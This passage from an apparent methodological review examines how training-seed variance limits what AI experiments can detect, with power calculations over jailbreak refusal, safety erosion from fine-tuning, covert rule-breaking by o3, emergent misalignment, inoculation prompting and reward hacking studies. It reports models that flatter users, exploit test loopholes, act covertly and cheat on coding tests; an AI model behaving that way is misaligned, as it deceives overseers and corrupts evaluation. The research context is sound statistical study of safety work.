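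Individual answers can also change between runs while the average stays steady. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied ten pretraining runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was mostly similar across seeds, but agreement on individual answers was only about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some measures of gender bias varied widely, which the researchers attribute to unreliable tests rather than real differences in bias.

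### When runs split into two groups

The standard deviation describes seed noise poorly when some runs learn a behavior and others don't. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026), small models learned to turn English statements into questions from examples that fit two different grammatical rules. They were then tested on sentences that distinguished between the rules. Of 80 six-layer models trained on one data mix and differing only in random seed, most scored about 100%, while some scored about 0%.

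Zhao and colleagues saw a similar split in larger models, though they didn't repeat the pretraining. They took a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, replaced the weights in its final attention layer and output layer with random values, and continued training it 80 times on each mix of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mix, most runs failed to produce valid multiple-choice answers. At 10%, the runs split into a group that could and a group that couldn't. Above 20%, all 80 runs scored near or above chance. The split at 10% remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, so pass-or-fail scoring didn't cause it. The split didn't appear in the training loss, whose distribution had a single smooth peak.

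An intervention can thus change how many runs acquire a failure without changing how often the affected runs fail. If a share q of runs fail at some fixed rate and the rest never fail, the relative spread is √((1 − q)/q). It is 1 when half the runs have the failure and 3 when one in ten does. With one in ten, detecting a halving of the average failure rate by comparing averages would take about 350 runs per arm.

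Ordinary pretraining also produces occasional bad runs. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten models with 410 million parameters had sudden jumps in training loss and finished with unusually low accuracy. The researchers could predict these poor results from statistics of the models' weights, but only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when stopping a bad run would save little compute.

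### Does the spread shrink in larger models?

These studies show no reliable trend toward more consistent results in larger models. Chang and colleagues compared three model sizes for one data recipe, with three pretraining runs and four post-training seeds per run at each size. By the judge's labels, the non-refusal rates of the 12 models at each size ranged from 74.6% to 80.5% at 150 million parameters, from 63.5% to 77.5% at 300 million, and from 46.2% to 51.9% at a billion. The range was widest at 300 million, where two of the three pretraining runs were scheduled to train for longer than the third. Their learning rates may therefore have differed from the third's at the checkpoint used, which could have widened the range.

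Van der Wal and colleagues found both of their bad runs at the largest of five model sizes. If two bad runs were equally likely to be any of the 50, both would be at the largest size about 4% of the time, and both would be at the same size about 18% of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that larger models are less stable. Their published variances can't be compared across sizes, because they rescaled the scores separately for each size.

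Zhao and colleagues' results are mixed on whether larger models avoid splitting into two groups. On the grammar task, three-layer models formed a single group around 70%, while six-layer models split into two. With 10% exam questions in the training mix, the half-billion-parameter Qwen model split into two groups, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently reached at least about the level of guessing. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger model also trained for five passes through the data instead of two. The larger model showed the same split when the mix contained fewer exam questions, so in that case greater size changed how much data it took to get past the unstable stage but didn't remove the stage.

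Among the models these four studies pretrained with more than one seed, the largest are Madaan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models, which had no safety training. None of the studies measures how safety failures vary between pretraining runs at the sizes developers deploy.

### From common failures to rare ones

For Chang and colleagues' jailbreak prompts, the relative spread is 3.44 / 52.8, or 0.065, much smaller than the 0.5 assumed for the chatbot. Correcting for the judge's errors hardly changes the ratio, because the correction lowers the average and the spread by nearly the same factor. Using 0.065 for the chatbot would assume that the relative spread stays the same when failures are 500 times rarer. It is just as simple to assume that seed noise shifts the log-odds of failure by the same amount at any base rate, as in the logit-normal model, or that the intraclass correlation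 stays constant.

| What stays the same | Relative spread at 1 in 1,000 | Minimum runs per arm to detect a halving |
|---|---|---|
| Relative spread | 0.065 | 1 |
| Standard deviation of the log-odds | 0.14 | 1 |
| Intraclass correlation | 2.2 | about 190 |

Three runs per arm would be ample under the first two assumptions, even with a t-test, but under the third the experiment is infeasible for almost anyone who has to repeat pretraining. All three assumptions fit the measurements of the common failure, so those measurements can't show which one to use.

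Other results from the same study suggest that the relative spread depends on the behavior. Chang and colleagues published separate rates for 12 models trained with one data recipe, which lets readers compare three kinds of failure.

| Failure | Average rate | Range across 12 models | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not refusing a jailbreak prompt | 49% | 46% to 51% | 0.04 |
| Not refusing a plain harmful request | 26% | 22% to 30% | 0.09 |
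| Refusing a harmless request | 33% | 26% to 43% | 0.16 |

In the same models, the relative spread for wrongly refusing harmless requests was about four times as large as the relative spread for jailbreaks. The base rate alone doesn't explain how the failures rank by relative spread, because the models wrongly refused harmless requests more often than they answered plain harmful ones. These 12 models come from only three pretraining runs, so each figure is imprecise. Even the most common failures can differ severalfold in relative spread, so a developer planning an experiment on a rare failure would need to measure the spread for that failure.

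## Variance measured by repeating fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model, so repeating it takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, and more researchers have done it. The standard deviation between Chang and colleagues' post-training seeds was 2.1 percentage points. In other studies of fine-tuning, and of *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model on rewards for its own outputs, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.2 to 36 points.

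### Three batches of data, eight seeds

Sahu and Pandey did the most to find out where the variation comes from. Their agent, a 35-billion-parameter model called Holo3, looks at a screenshot and chooses one action at a time. It had characteristic failures on copies of commercial websites: on Fiverr it placed an order correctly and then sometimes kept clicking, on Shopify it left the merchant's name blank, and on Indeed it never switched on the filter for remote jobs. For each failure, a second model supplied the right action, and the researchers fine-tuned the agent on these corrections. They then counted how often the agent took the right action on screenshots from new attempts.

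The experiment used three separately collected batches of training data for each of the three tasks, with eight training seeds per batch. The table gives the standard deviation from each source in percentage points and the shares of variance calculated from those figures.

| | Fiverr | Shopify | Indeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 79% | 72% | 29% |
| Data draw | 10 | 10 | 26 |
| Training seed | 7 | 6.5 | 12 |
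| Leftover variation between runs | 18 | 13 | 22 |
| Choice of screenshots | 12 | 13 | 10 |
| Testing the same model again | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Data draw's share of variance | 16% | 21% | 48% |
| Training seed's share of variance | 8% | 9% | 10% |

On Indeed, the hardest task, the batch of data accounted for more of the variance than anything else. On the other two tasks, much of the variance remained after accounting for batch and seed. Sahu and Pandey attribute this remainder to nondeterminism in training. But they ran each combination of batch and seed only once, so the remainder also includes any interaction between batch and seed. Nondeterminism can certainly have a large effect, because when they retrained one identical configuration for Indeed, the success rate went from 5% to 86%.

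The 48% is imprecise because three batches are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. By a rough calculation, the data's true share on Indeed could be anywhere from about 20% to more than 75%.

### From 0 out of 14 to 86%

In an earlier draft of the same paper, Sahu and Pandey reported that fine-tuning could not repair the Indeed failure. Four attempts had produced a combined score of 0 out of 14, and they treated this as a limit on what training could teach the agent. They withdrew the claim after repeating one of the training methods with five seeds, which gave success rates of 81%, 24%, 86%, 0% and 76%. They also withdrew a smooth curve in which success rose from 47% to 82% as the number of training examples increased from 4 to 16. Over three data draws, the averages fell and then rose.

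The reported confidence interval for the five Indeed runs, 44% to 63%, is still calculated as if the 105 screenshots were independent. A t-interval based on the five runs extends from 5% to 100%. The repair clearly works in some runs, but five runs provide very little information about how well it works on average.

Sahu and Pandey use a power calculation to separate two kinds of claim. Five runs or fewer are enough to show that a repair beats an untrained agent that almost never takes the right action. Showing that the Shopify repair, at 71% over five seeds, works better than the Indeed repair, at 53%, takes about 46 runs per condition. The figure follows from the usual formula with their two standard deviations, 0.26 and 0.35:

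K = 7.85 × (0.26² + 0.35²) / 0.18² ≈ 46

Those standard deviations were calculated using the number of runs as the divisor. The usual estimate uses one less than the number of runs, which raises the answer to about 58.

The evidence that Indeed runs fall into two groups is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper reports that a test "rejects unimodality", but the p-value was 0.07 with ten runs and 0.38 with five. A distribution with two peaks, near 9% and 80%, fit the ten results better than a distribution with one. The estimated 30% chance of a bad run comes from three of the ten runs, which had success rates below 10%, and its 95% interval is about 7% to 65%. In a set of 23 runs scored on fewer screenshots, 7 were bad. This agrees with the 30% estimate but doesn't show whether the runs form two groups or one wide spread.

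Sahu and Pandey applied this variation to another group's reported gain of 7.7 points. With a standard deviation of about 30 points, a comparison of single runs would get the direction of that gain wrong 33% to 44% of the time. The other group's training may have been much steadier, so these figures show the risk of relying on single runs but don't estimate the error rate for that result.

### A worked example with three seeds

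*ufakzeka-1*, the report on a small Turkish language model, describes a test of whether the chatbot still remembered the user's name after a long story, without confusing it with a character's name. Three models trained on identical data with different seeds failed 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials.

Sampling error might explain the gap, so the first step is to test for it. The three models failed 30 times in 150 trials, or 20%. If all three had a true failure rate of 20%, each would average 10 failures, with a variance of 50 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 8. The chi-squared statistic adds up the squared distances from 10 and divides by this variance:

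χ² = (7² + 1² + 8²) / 8 = 14.25

With three groups, the chi-squared statistic has two degrees of freedom. If the groups differed only because of sampling error, the probability of a value of at least 14.25 would be e^(−14.25/2), or about 0.0008, so sampling error alone is a poor explanation for the differences.

The variance of 3, 9 and 18 is 57. Subtracting the sampling variance of 8 leaves 49, the estimated variance due to differences in the true rates. The standard deviation between runs is therefore 7 failures, and dividing by the mean of 10 gives a relative spread, c, of 0.7. Detecting a halving of this failure's rate would take at least 20 runs per arm.

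Three runs are too few to estimate c precisely. Under a normal approximation, its 95% interval starts at about 0.27 and extends past 2, the highest value possible for a rate that averages 20%. The minimum number of runs per arm could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 157.

The developer, Sait Furkan Teke, later enlarged the test to 200 trials and trained a new recipe with three seeds. The resulting models failed 46, 30 and 59 times. The same steps give a chi-squared statistic of 12.1, a p-value of 0.002 and a c of 0.29, which requires at least 4 runs per arm. The released model had failed 38 times on the enlarged test, so comparing it with one run of the new recipe would have shown a 21% rise, a 21% drop or a 55% rise, depending on the seed.

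The released model may also show the danger of picking a lucky seed. It has the lowest deflection rate of its recipe's three seeds, and if the report lists its results in the same order throughout, it is also the model that failed 3 times in 50. Its failure rate would then have risen from 6% on the small test to 19% on the larger one. The added questions may have been harder, or the first result may have been partly luck, in which case the estimate of 0.7 for c is too high.

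### Safety scores after ordinary fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to carry out harmful requests. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, measured how much this effect varies. They fine-tuned two models, with one and seven billion parameters, on two general-purpose instruction data sets, using five random seeds for each pairing of model and data set. After every pass through the data, they gave each model 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share it fulfilled.

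In the most extreme case, one-billion-parameter models trained for four passes on the same data fulfilled between 73% and 82% of the requests. Sampling error could produce much of that gap. With 440 independent requests, each rate has a standard error of about 2 points, and five models with the same true rate would typically span 4.6 points. A range of 9 points would occur about 1% of the time, but this case was the most extreme of the 20 combinations of model, data and training length that Fraser and colleagues tested. However, all the models answered the same requests, so the real sampling error was smaller than this calculation assumes.

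Either way, the spread is small compared with the effect of fine-tuning on the original data, which raised the score substantially for every pairing of model and data set. A comparison of two fine-tuning recipes whose scores differ by a few points would be much less reliable. The same problem affected one of the paper's own comparisons, in which the smaller model was more harmful on average when it sampled its answers more randomly. The ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher with one seed might have concluded the opposite.

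Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and found very different amounts of variation within the same three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model.

| Seed | Average accuracy | Logic score | Missing answer line | Reasoning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 10% | 100% |
| 43 | 68.7% | 35.6% | 41% | 100% |
| 44 | 76.4% | 54.0% | 3% | 100% |

The seed had no visible effect on the language of the reasoning, but the rate at which the model left out the required answer line varied by a factor of 14 across seeds. That rate had a relative spread of about 1.1, compared with 0.17 for the rate of wrong answers. The perfect score for reasoning in Greek is partly a ceiling effect, as Kirouane and Petrocheilos acknowledge, though the length of the reasoning was also fairly stable.

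They calculated that confirming their largest data effect, 6.3 points of accuracy, at 90% power would take about 11 seeds per arm, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. They could not run enough seeds for either. At 80% power, the numbers would be 8 and 30.

### When the spread is larger than the effect

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give similar outputs to related prompts or across repeated samples. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven versions of this training on models they had deliberately given a flaw, such as agreeing with users' mistakes or exploiting loopholes in a test. They used five seeds for each of five models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and one seed for each of two 70-billion-parameter models.

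The standard deviation of the change in misbehavior was often larger than the average change. Africa and Mani therefore reported the share of runs in which a flaw became less common. Loophole-seeking fell in 63% of 175 runs, while agreement with users' mistakes fell in 25% of 174. A few extreme runs affect this share less than they would affect an average, but a drop of 1 point counts the same as a drop of 50.

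Another problem is that Africa and Mani tested the shares against 50% as if all the runs were independent. The study had only 108 flawed models, an average of 27 for each flaw, so one model typically contributed six or seven runs. If runs from the same model had an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect would be about 2.6. The p-value for loophole-seeking would rise from below 0.001 to about 0.03, while the result for agreement with users' mistakes would remain very strong.

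Some effects were large enough to be clear despite the variation between runs. One method reduced loophole-seeking in all 20 of its runs, by an average of 55 points.

### Reinforcement learning can be noisy or steady

Reinforcement learning gives seed noise another way to grow, because the model generates many of the examples it learns from. A small difference early in training can change which answers the model tries, which changes its rewards and therefore the next round of training.

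*Why2Speak* (2026) trained models with two rewards, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, and measured how strongly behavior depended on reasoning. Three seeds with the accuracy reward scored +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Three with the faithfulness reward scored +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Each run's score differed significantly from that run's own controls, even though one accuracy run had a negative score and the other two had positive scores. The two averages differ by 0.056, with a standard error of 0.054. If the estimated standard deviations were right, detecting a difference of that size would take about 23 runs per reward.

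In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a field report on experiments with one or a few graphics processors, Verma (2026) uses the standard deviation between seeds to calculate how many runs an experiment needs. That standard deviation was about 5 percentage points, so detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per arm, a gain of 3 points takes 44, and a gain of 2 points takes 99. Verma warns against using the variation between checkpoints of one run, or the sampling error of the test, in this calculation.

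Verma also found that models trained with weights stored at 4-bit precision had about a third the standard deviation of models trained at higher precision, which cut the required number of runs in one case from 56 to about 7. It would be useful to check this elsewhere, because a ratio of two standard deviations is hard to estimate. With five runs per arm and equal true standard deviations, one estimate would be at least three times the other about 6% of the time. Verma had earlier claimed, based on one seed, that low precision did not harm quality, but this did not hold in further runs.

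Results varied much less between runs in other reinforcement learning experiments. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained programming models with three seeds per setting. The standard deviation of success rates was at most 0.5 points for 32-billion-parameter models and 0.7 to 1.0 points for 7-billion-parameter models. *DAGent* (2026), which trained research agents, had standard deviations below 1.6 points, and no single seed reversed its ranking of two training methods. In *WinDOM* (2026), three runs of a model that finds items on a screen differed by at most 0.9 points on each of three tests.

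Reducing the standard deviation from 5 points to 0.5 cuts the required number of runs by a factor of 100, so an experiment to detect a 2-point gain could need two or three runs per arm instead of 99. But an estimate of the standard deviation from three seeds can easily be too low. If the measured value is 0.5 points, the true value could be as high as 3.1, and the experiment would then need 39 runs per arm.

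### What "seed variance" measures

The steady and noisy results measure different quantities. Researchers change different things between runs and often call all of them "the seed". Several of these studies trained an *adapter*, a small set of added weights, and left the original model's weights unchanged.

| Study | What varied | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Sahu and Pandey | Training data, seed, hardware nondeterminism | Original model |
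| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Adapter's starting weights, data order | Original model, training data |
| Fraser and colleagues | Training seed and, in some tests, sampled answers | Original model, training data |
| *DAGent* | Adapter's starting weights, data order | Original model, other training settings |
| *WinDOM* | Data sampling, the model's own attempts, optimizer randomness | Model from the previous training stage |
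| *SHARD* (2026) | Sampled answers only | The trained model |

The term is used loosely in the last row. The "multi-seed" analysis in *SHARD*, a method for making models both safe and helpful, resampled answers five times from one trained model, because retraining every model was too expensive. The paper states that this does not replace retraining, but a reader who saw only "five seeds" could mistake it for five training runs.

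Fraser and colleagues separated these sources more carefully. They sampled answers repeatedly from one fine-tuned model, and separately compared models trained with different seeds. Making each model always choose its most probable next word removed the variation from answer sampling and left only the differences caused by training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) couldn't separate the sources. It trained one defense against harmful fine-tuning twice and got refusal rates of 20% and 40%, but each test used random sampling on ten prompts, so the rates differed by only two answers.

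The term "new data" is just as ambiguous, since it can mean independently collected batches or different subsets of one batch. Sahu and Pandey found that the standard deviation on their hardest task was 36 points with independent batches but only 18 points with subsets. Three of the ten runs on independent batches failed badly, compared with none of the 24 runs on subsets. Because the required number of runs is proportional to the variance, a developer who estimated it from subsets would plan only a quarter of the runs needed for a claim about newly collected data.

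*Memory or a Clock?*, the study of game-playing agents, has one of the clearest designs. It fixed 30 seeds in a plan written before training and used the same seeds for both types of agent. Each trained agent played every map several times, which made it possible to separate four sources of variation: differences between seeds, differences between maps, the tendency of some seeds to do better on particular maps, and random variation when one agent replays one map. Sahu and Pandey would have to train each combination of batch and seed at least twice to split their leftover variation in the same way.

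None of the studies in the table repeated pretraining, so their spreads apply only to claims about a particular starting model. How much variation this leaves out may depend on the kind of model. Chang and colleagues cite an analysis of BERT models in which changing the fine-tuning seed altered more predictions than changing the pretraining seed, but their own estimate for jailbreaks was the opposite.

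### Similar failure rates, very different spreads

The base rate didn't explain the differences in relative spread between failures in Chang and colleagues' models, and a study of image generators suggests the same. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained five generators on images of which 1.21% were unsafe, and five on images with the unsafe ones removed. It measured each generator's output five times, using 10,000 images each time.

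Generators trained on data that included unsafe images produced unsafe output about 22% of the time, compared with about 18% for those trained without them. With the unsafe images included, the training seed accounted for only 6% of the variance in these measurements, a standard deviation of about 0.2 percentage points. With the images removed, the seed accounted for 55% of the variance, a standard deviation of about 2 points. Removing the images lowered the average rate but made it vary more between training runs, so a power calculation based only on runs with the original data would have underestimated the noise.

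The paper's 95% interval for the filtered data, 16.7% to 18.8%, is calculated as if the 25 measurements were independent. If only the five training runs are counted as independent, the interval widens to roughly 15% to 20%. The gap of about 4 points between the two data sets still looks real.

The next table lists failures that occurred about a fifth of the time. The values of c are calculated from the published results, and the last column gives the minimum number of runs needed to detect a halving of the failure rate if the estimate of c is right.

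| Failure | Average rate | Runs | Relative spread, c | Minimum runs per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe image, unsafe training images included | 22% | 5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Unsafe image, unsafe training images removed | 18% | 5 | 0.11 | 1 |
| Forgetting the user's name, later Turkish recipe | 23% | 3 | 0.29 | 4 |
| Forgetting the user's name, released Turkish recipe | 20% | 3 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Not stopping after a Fiverr order | 21% | 24 | 1.0 | 43 |
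| Leaving out the answer line in Greek tests | 18% | 3 | 1.1 | 50 |

Most of these estimates are imprecise, and the Fiverr figure includes variation from new batches of data while the others don't. But these two factors alone can't explain a range as wide as 0.01 to 1.1. The value of 0.5 assumed for the chatbot falls inside that range, but the range is so wide that almost any other assumed value would too.

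In Sahu and Pandey's study, the relative spread was larger where failures were less common. It was 0.5 on Indeed, where the agent failed 71% of the time, 0.6 on Shopify at 28%, and 1.0 on Fiverr at 21%. If this pattern continued at lower failure rates, effects on rare failures would be harder to detect. But arithmetic accounts for some of the pattern, because the relative spread can't exceed 0.64 when the failure rate averages 71%. Three tasks are also too few to establish a trend.

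### Failures below 1%

No published study appears to have measured how much a failure rate below 1% varies between repeated fine-tuning or reinforcement learning runs. The closest is *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), which calculated the probability that a small language model would begin its response to a toxic prompt with an offensive word. This method lets researchers study very unlikely outputs without sampling until one appears. The experiments used five seeds, but they aimed to forecast the highest-risk prompts from a smaller sample, not to estimate how much the average failure rate varied between runs.

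Researchers often prefer to use their compute for more models or data sets instead of repeating every run. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) fine-tuned eight models on 13 data sets and used one seed for each of the 104 combinations, because more seeds would have required substantially more compute. Its uncertainty estimates therefore include uncertainty from the test data but not variation between training runs.

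The tests are also too small. A model that fails once in 1,000 outputs would average less than half a failure on 440 prompts, so even a tenfold difference between two runs could easily go unnoticed. The chatbot's developer would need about 40,000 outputs from each model at c = 0.5. Researchers who still have several fine-tuned copies of one model could collect those outputs without training anything new. Five copies would give only a rough estimate of c, but the estimate would be made at the right base rate.

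## What published intervention studies and developer reports could detect

Readers can work out what a published comparison could have detected from its number of runs, even if the researchers did no power calculation. If the two arms have K₁ and K₂ runs, and the standard deviation between runs is s percentage points, the smallest true difference that the comparison would detect with 80% power is

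2.80 × s × √(1/K₁ + 1/K₂)

The formula describes the best case because it leaves out sampling error and assumes that the researchers know s. For a study with one run per arm, the reader has to take s from another source. Chang and colleagues found a standard deviation of 2.1 points between post-training seeds, which is a sensible starting point, although other studies of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning found values from 0.2 to 36 points.

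### Three runs and a null result

*Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and post-training in which developers train a model on selected documents. Some researchers hope that documents about well-behaved AI systems will make a model behave well later. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested this idea on a model about the size of o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model. One copy trained on 230,000 synthetic documents, about 340 million tokens, in which AI systems chose the aligned action. A second copy trained on the same number of documents in which AI systems chose the misaligned action, and a third had no midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning post-training, with no safety training. Each condition had one run.

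On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the three models scored in the expected order. This order did not hold on more realistic tests. The two midtrained models had similar scores on five of seven chat evaluations. On a sixth, the model midtrained on documents about misaligned systems behaved better. When the models were tested as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly.

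With one run per arm and s at 2 points, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is 2.80 × 2 × √2, or about 8 points. If reinforcement learning made these models as variable as those in Verma's field report, with s at 5 points, that difference would rise to about 20 points.

The null result still counts against a large effect. If s is 2 and two models have equal scores, the 95% interval for the difference between their recipes runs from −5.5 to +5.5 points. The earlier study by Tice and colleagues that supplied the documents found about 75% alignment on the multiple-choice questions after aligned documents and 60% after misaligned ones. If that 15-point gap had carried over to the chat tests, OpenAI would very probably have detected it at s = 2 and would have had a slightly better than even chance at s = 5. The experiment is therefore informative for a developer who hoped midtraining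 could replace safety training, but not for one who hoped for a three-point improvement.

Both midtrained models scored at least as well as the baseline on every chat evaluation. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment may make the subject more prominent to a model, whether the stories end well or badly. But both comparisons use the same single baseline run. If the three recipes were equivalent, the baseline would have a one-in-three chance of having the lowest true score on any given test, and a run that does badly on one test may well do badly on others. Repeating only the baseline would show whether that run was unlucky.

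Better evidence supports the finding that scores on nearly all the chat evaluations rose during reinforcement learning. The experiment compared earlier and later checkpoints within each of three runs.

### Large and small effects in one study

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) used models of up to 110 billion parameters and up to a billion tokens of midtraining, mostly with one training seed per configuration. The models assigned crews to trading voyages in an invented world, and could either follow a charter that shared work fairly or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers midtrained models on documents about one of these motives, then fine-tuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. They tested each model on 3,000 decisions in which the motives conflicted.

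After midtraining on the charter, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed it in 90% of decisions, compared with 37% for a control model midtrained on unrelated text. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%) with examples that favored the cheapest crew reduced the 90% to 13%.

Sampling error on 3,000 independent decisions is less than a percentage point. The control models give a rough idea of the variation between runs. Four controls based on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 were trained on different amounts of unrelated text. They followed the charter in 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of decisions, a standard deviation of 7.7 points, with no steady trend as the amount of text increased. For the 12-billion-parameter version, the rates were 21%, 29%, 18% and 22%, a standard deviation of 4.7 points. By the formula, a comparison with one run per arm could detect differences of about 31 points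 with the larger model and 18 with the smaller. Each standard deviation is estimated from only four runs, so the true value could be several times larger.

The fall of 77 points is well beyond either figure. The same 2% change also cut charter-following in other models, from 75% to 5% in the larger Gemma model and from 65% to 9% in the smaller one. These were separate training runs, though not repeats of one recipe, and chance would have had to produce a drop of more than 50 points each time.

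Some smaller effects in the same paper are much less certain. Baines and colleagues also tested two charter rules that appeared in the midtraining documents but never determined the answer in the fine-tuning examples. Midtraining raised compliance with these rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in the larger Gemma model. If runs vary as much on this measure as the controls did on the main one, a single pair of runs would usually miss a true gain of 11 points. The paper also measures how much of that gain remains after removing worked examples from the documents, which requires detecting differences smaller than 11 points. An 8-point difference between two models after reinforcement learning is equally hard to interpret.

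Baines and colleagues did repeat the final fine-tuning several times from shared midtrained parents. These repeats measure only the noise from the last stage.

### When one pair of runs is enough

A reader can reverse the power calculation to find how variable training would have to be for chance to explain an observed drop. Suppose that each arm has one run and many outputs, and that the logarithms of the failure rates are normally distributed. The table gives the relative spread, c, at which each drop would be just significant at the 5% level.

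| Observed drop in the failure rate | Relative spread at which it is borderline |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 1.0 |
| 97% | 2.0 |

The last row corresponds to a result in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). After training against covert rule-breaking, the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The relative spreads calculated earlier for failures that happen about a fifth of the time reached 1.1. Ordinary seed noise could easily explain a halving, but it would be a poor explanation for a 97% drop, even if each rate came from a single run. Claiming a halving from one pair of runs therefore requires separate evidence that c is below 0.25.

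*Emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it harmful in general, also became known through a large effect. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with undisclosed security flaws, using 10 runs for this recipe and 6 for each control recipe. The models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers to eight unrelated questions about 20% of the time, and the controls almost never did. That design could have detected a 20-point difference even if s had been 14 points.

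The choice of questions was a bigger weakness than the number of runs. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out that Betley and colleagues chose the eight questions afterwards because they showed interesting behavior. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. More training runs would have made the estimate more precise but still inflated.

Even a very large difference between models can be due to chance if runs of the same training recipe split into two groups. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, saw an extreme case while studying *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior look requested, in the hope that the model won't adopt it generally. They trained ten GPT-4.1 models, differing only in random seed, on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with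 the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". They then asked each model its name. When the instruction was instead to be funny when roleplaying, some of the models never called themselves Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time.

Suppose that 30% of a training recipe's runs avoid a failure by luck. If a change to the recipe has no effect, a developer who trains one old and one new model still has a 21% chance of seeing the old model fail and the new one avoid the failure. With three runs of each, the chance that all the old models fail and all the new ones don't is 0.7³ × 0.3³, or 0.9%. A few repeats are therefore enough to make a complete separation between old and new models convincing.

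Inoculation suppressed the Hitler persona in nine of the ten runs when no instruction was added at test time, and Dubiński and colleagues left the tenth out of their analysis. Excluding it is reasonable for studying which prompts bring the persona back in models that seem safe, but the failed run matters to a developer who wants to know how reliably inoculation works. One failure in ten runs is compatible with a true failure probability between 0.3% and 45%.

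### What a few repeats add

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) shows what four or five runs per arm can establish. It studies models that learn during reinforcement learning to cheat on coding tests, a form of *reward hacking*. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that such models can become broadly misaligned and that inoculation prompting largely prevents this. Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B. They also cite another replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit from inoculation in the models it tested.

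Their new question was whether synthetic documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable could protect a model in advance. The documents seemed to increase misalignment. After learning to cheat, four models that had first been trained on the documents had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. Five models that had not been trained on them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. The ranges did not overlap, so a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.008, the smallest possible with this many runs.

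The two ranges suggest standard deviations of roughly 0.09 and 0.05, which would let the experiment detect a difference of about 0.14. The observed difference was about 0.15, so the design was just adequate to detect it and would usually have missed an effect half as large. Each score came from about 300 test conversations, and the error bars in the paper's main figure pool these conversations across runs. Jose and Stastny say that pooling can understate the variation between runs, and they repeat the analysis in an appendix with the run as the unit of analysis.

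Two training runs per arm can show that single runs can mislead, but they are too few to classify models reliably. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code with two seeds each. They scored 720 completions from every model for alignment on a scale from 0 to 10, and counted a model as consistently affected if insecure code made it significantly worse on both seeds. Two models met this criterion, and three others showed a significant effect on only one seed.

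| Model | Effect, first seed | Effect, second seed | Average | Significant on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 3.74 | both |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | 1.82 | one |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | 1.53 | one |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.12 | both |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.67 | one |

Qwen3-235B counts as consistently affected, but its average effect is smaller than those of two models that don't. Counting significant seeds mixes up the size of an effect with the precision of each test. The standard deviation of one measured effect, estimated from the differences between seeds, is about 0.66 points. A single pair of runs, one on each kind of code, could detect a true effect of about 1.9 points, and the average of two pairs could detect one of about 1.3. These estimates come only from models with at least one significant result, so they may not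 hold for the others.

Schreiber and Goldstein also recommend stopping fine-tuning early, before misalignment appears. They looked for the latest checkpoint at which the model trained on insecure code was not significantly worse than its counterpart. For Qwen3-235B this was step 24 of 40 with one seed and step 12 with the other. A non-significant difference doesn't establish that a checkpoint is safe, and searching several checkpoints makes such a result easier to find. An equivalence test would be more suitable. The large drops in misalignment at early checkpoints are convincing, but two seeds are too few to support the claim that early stopping eliminates misalignment.

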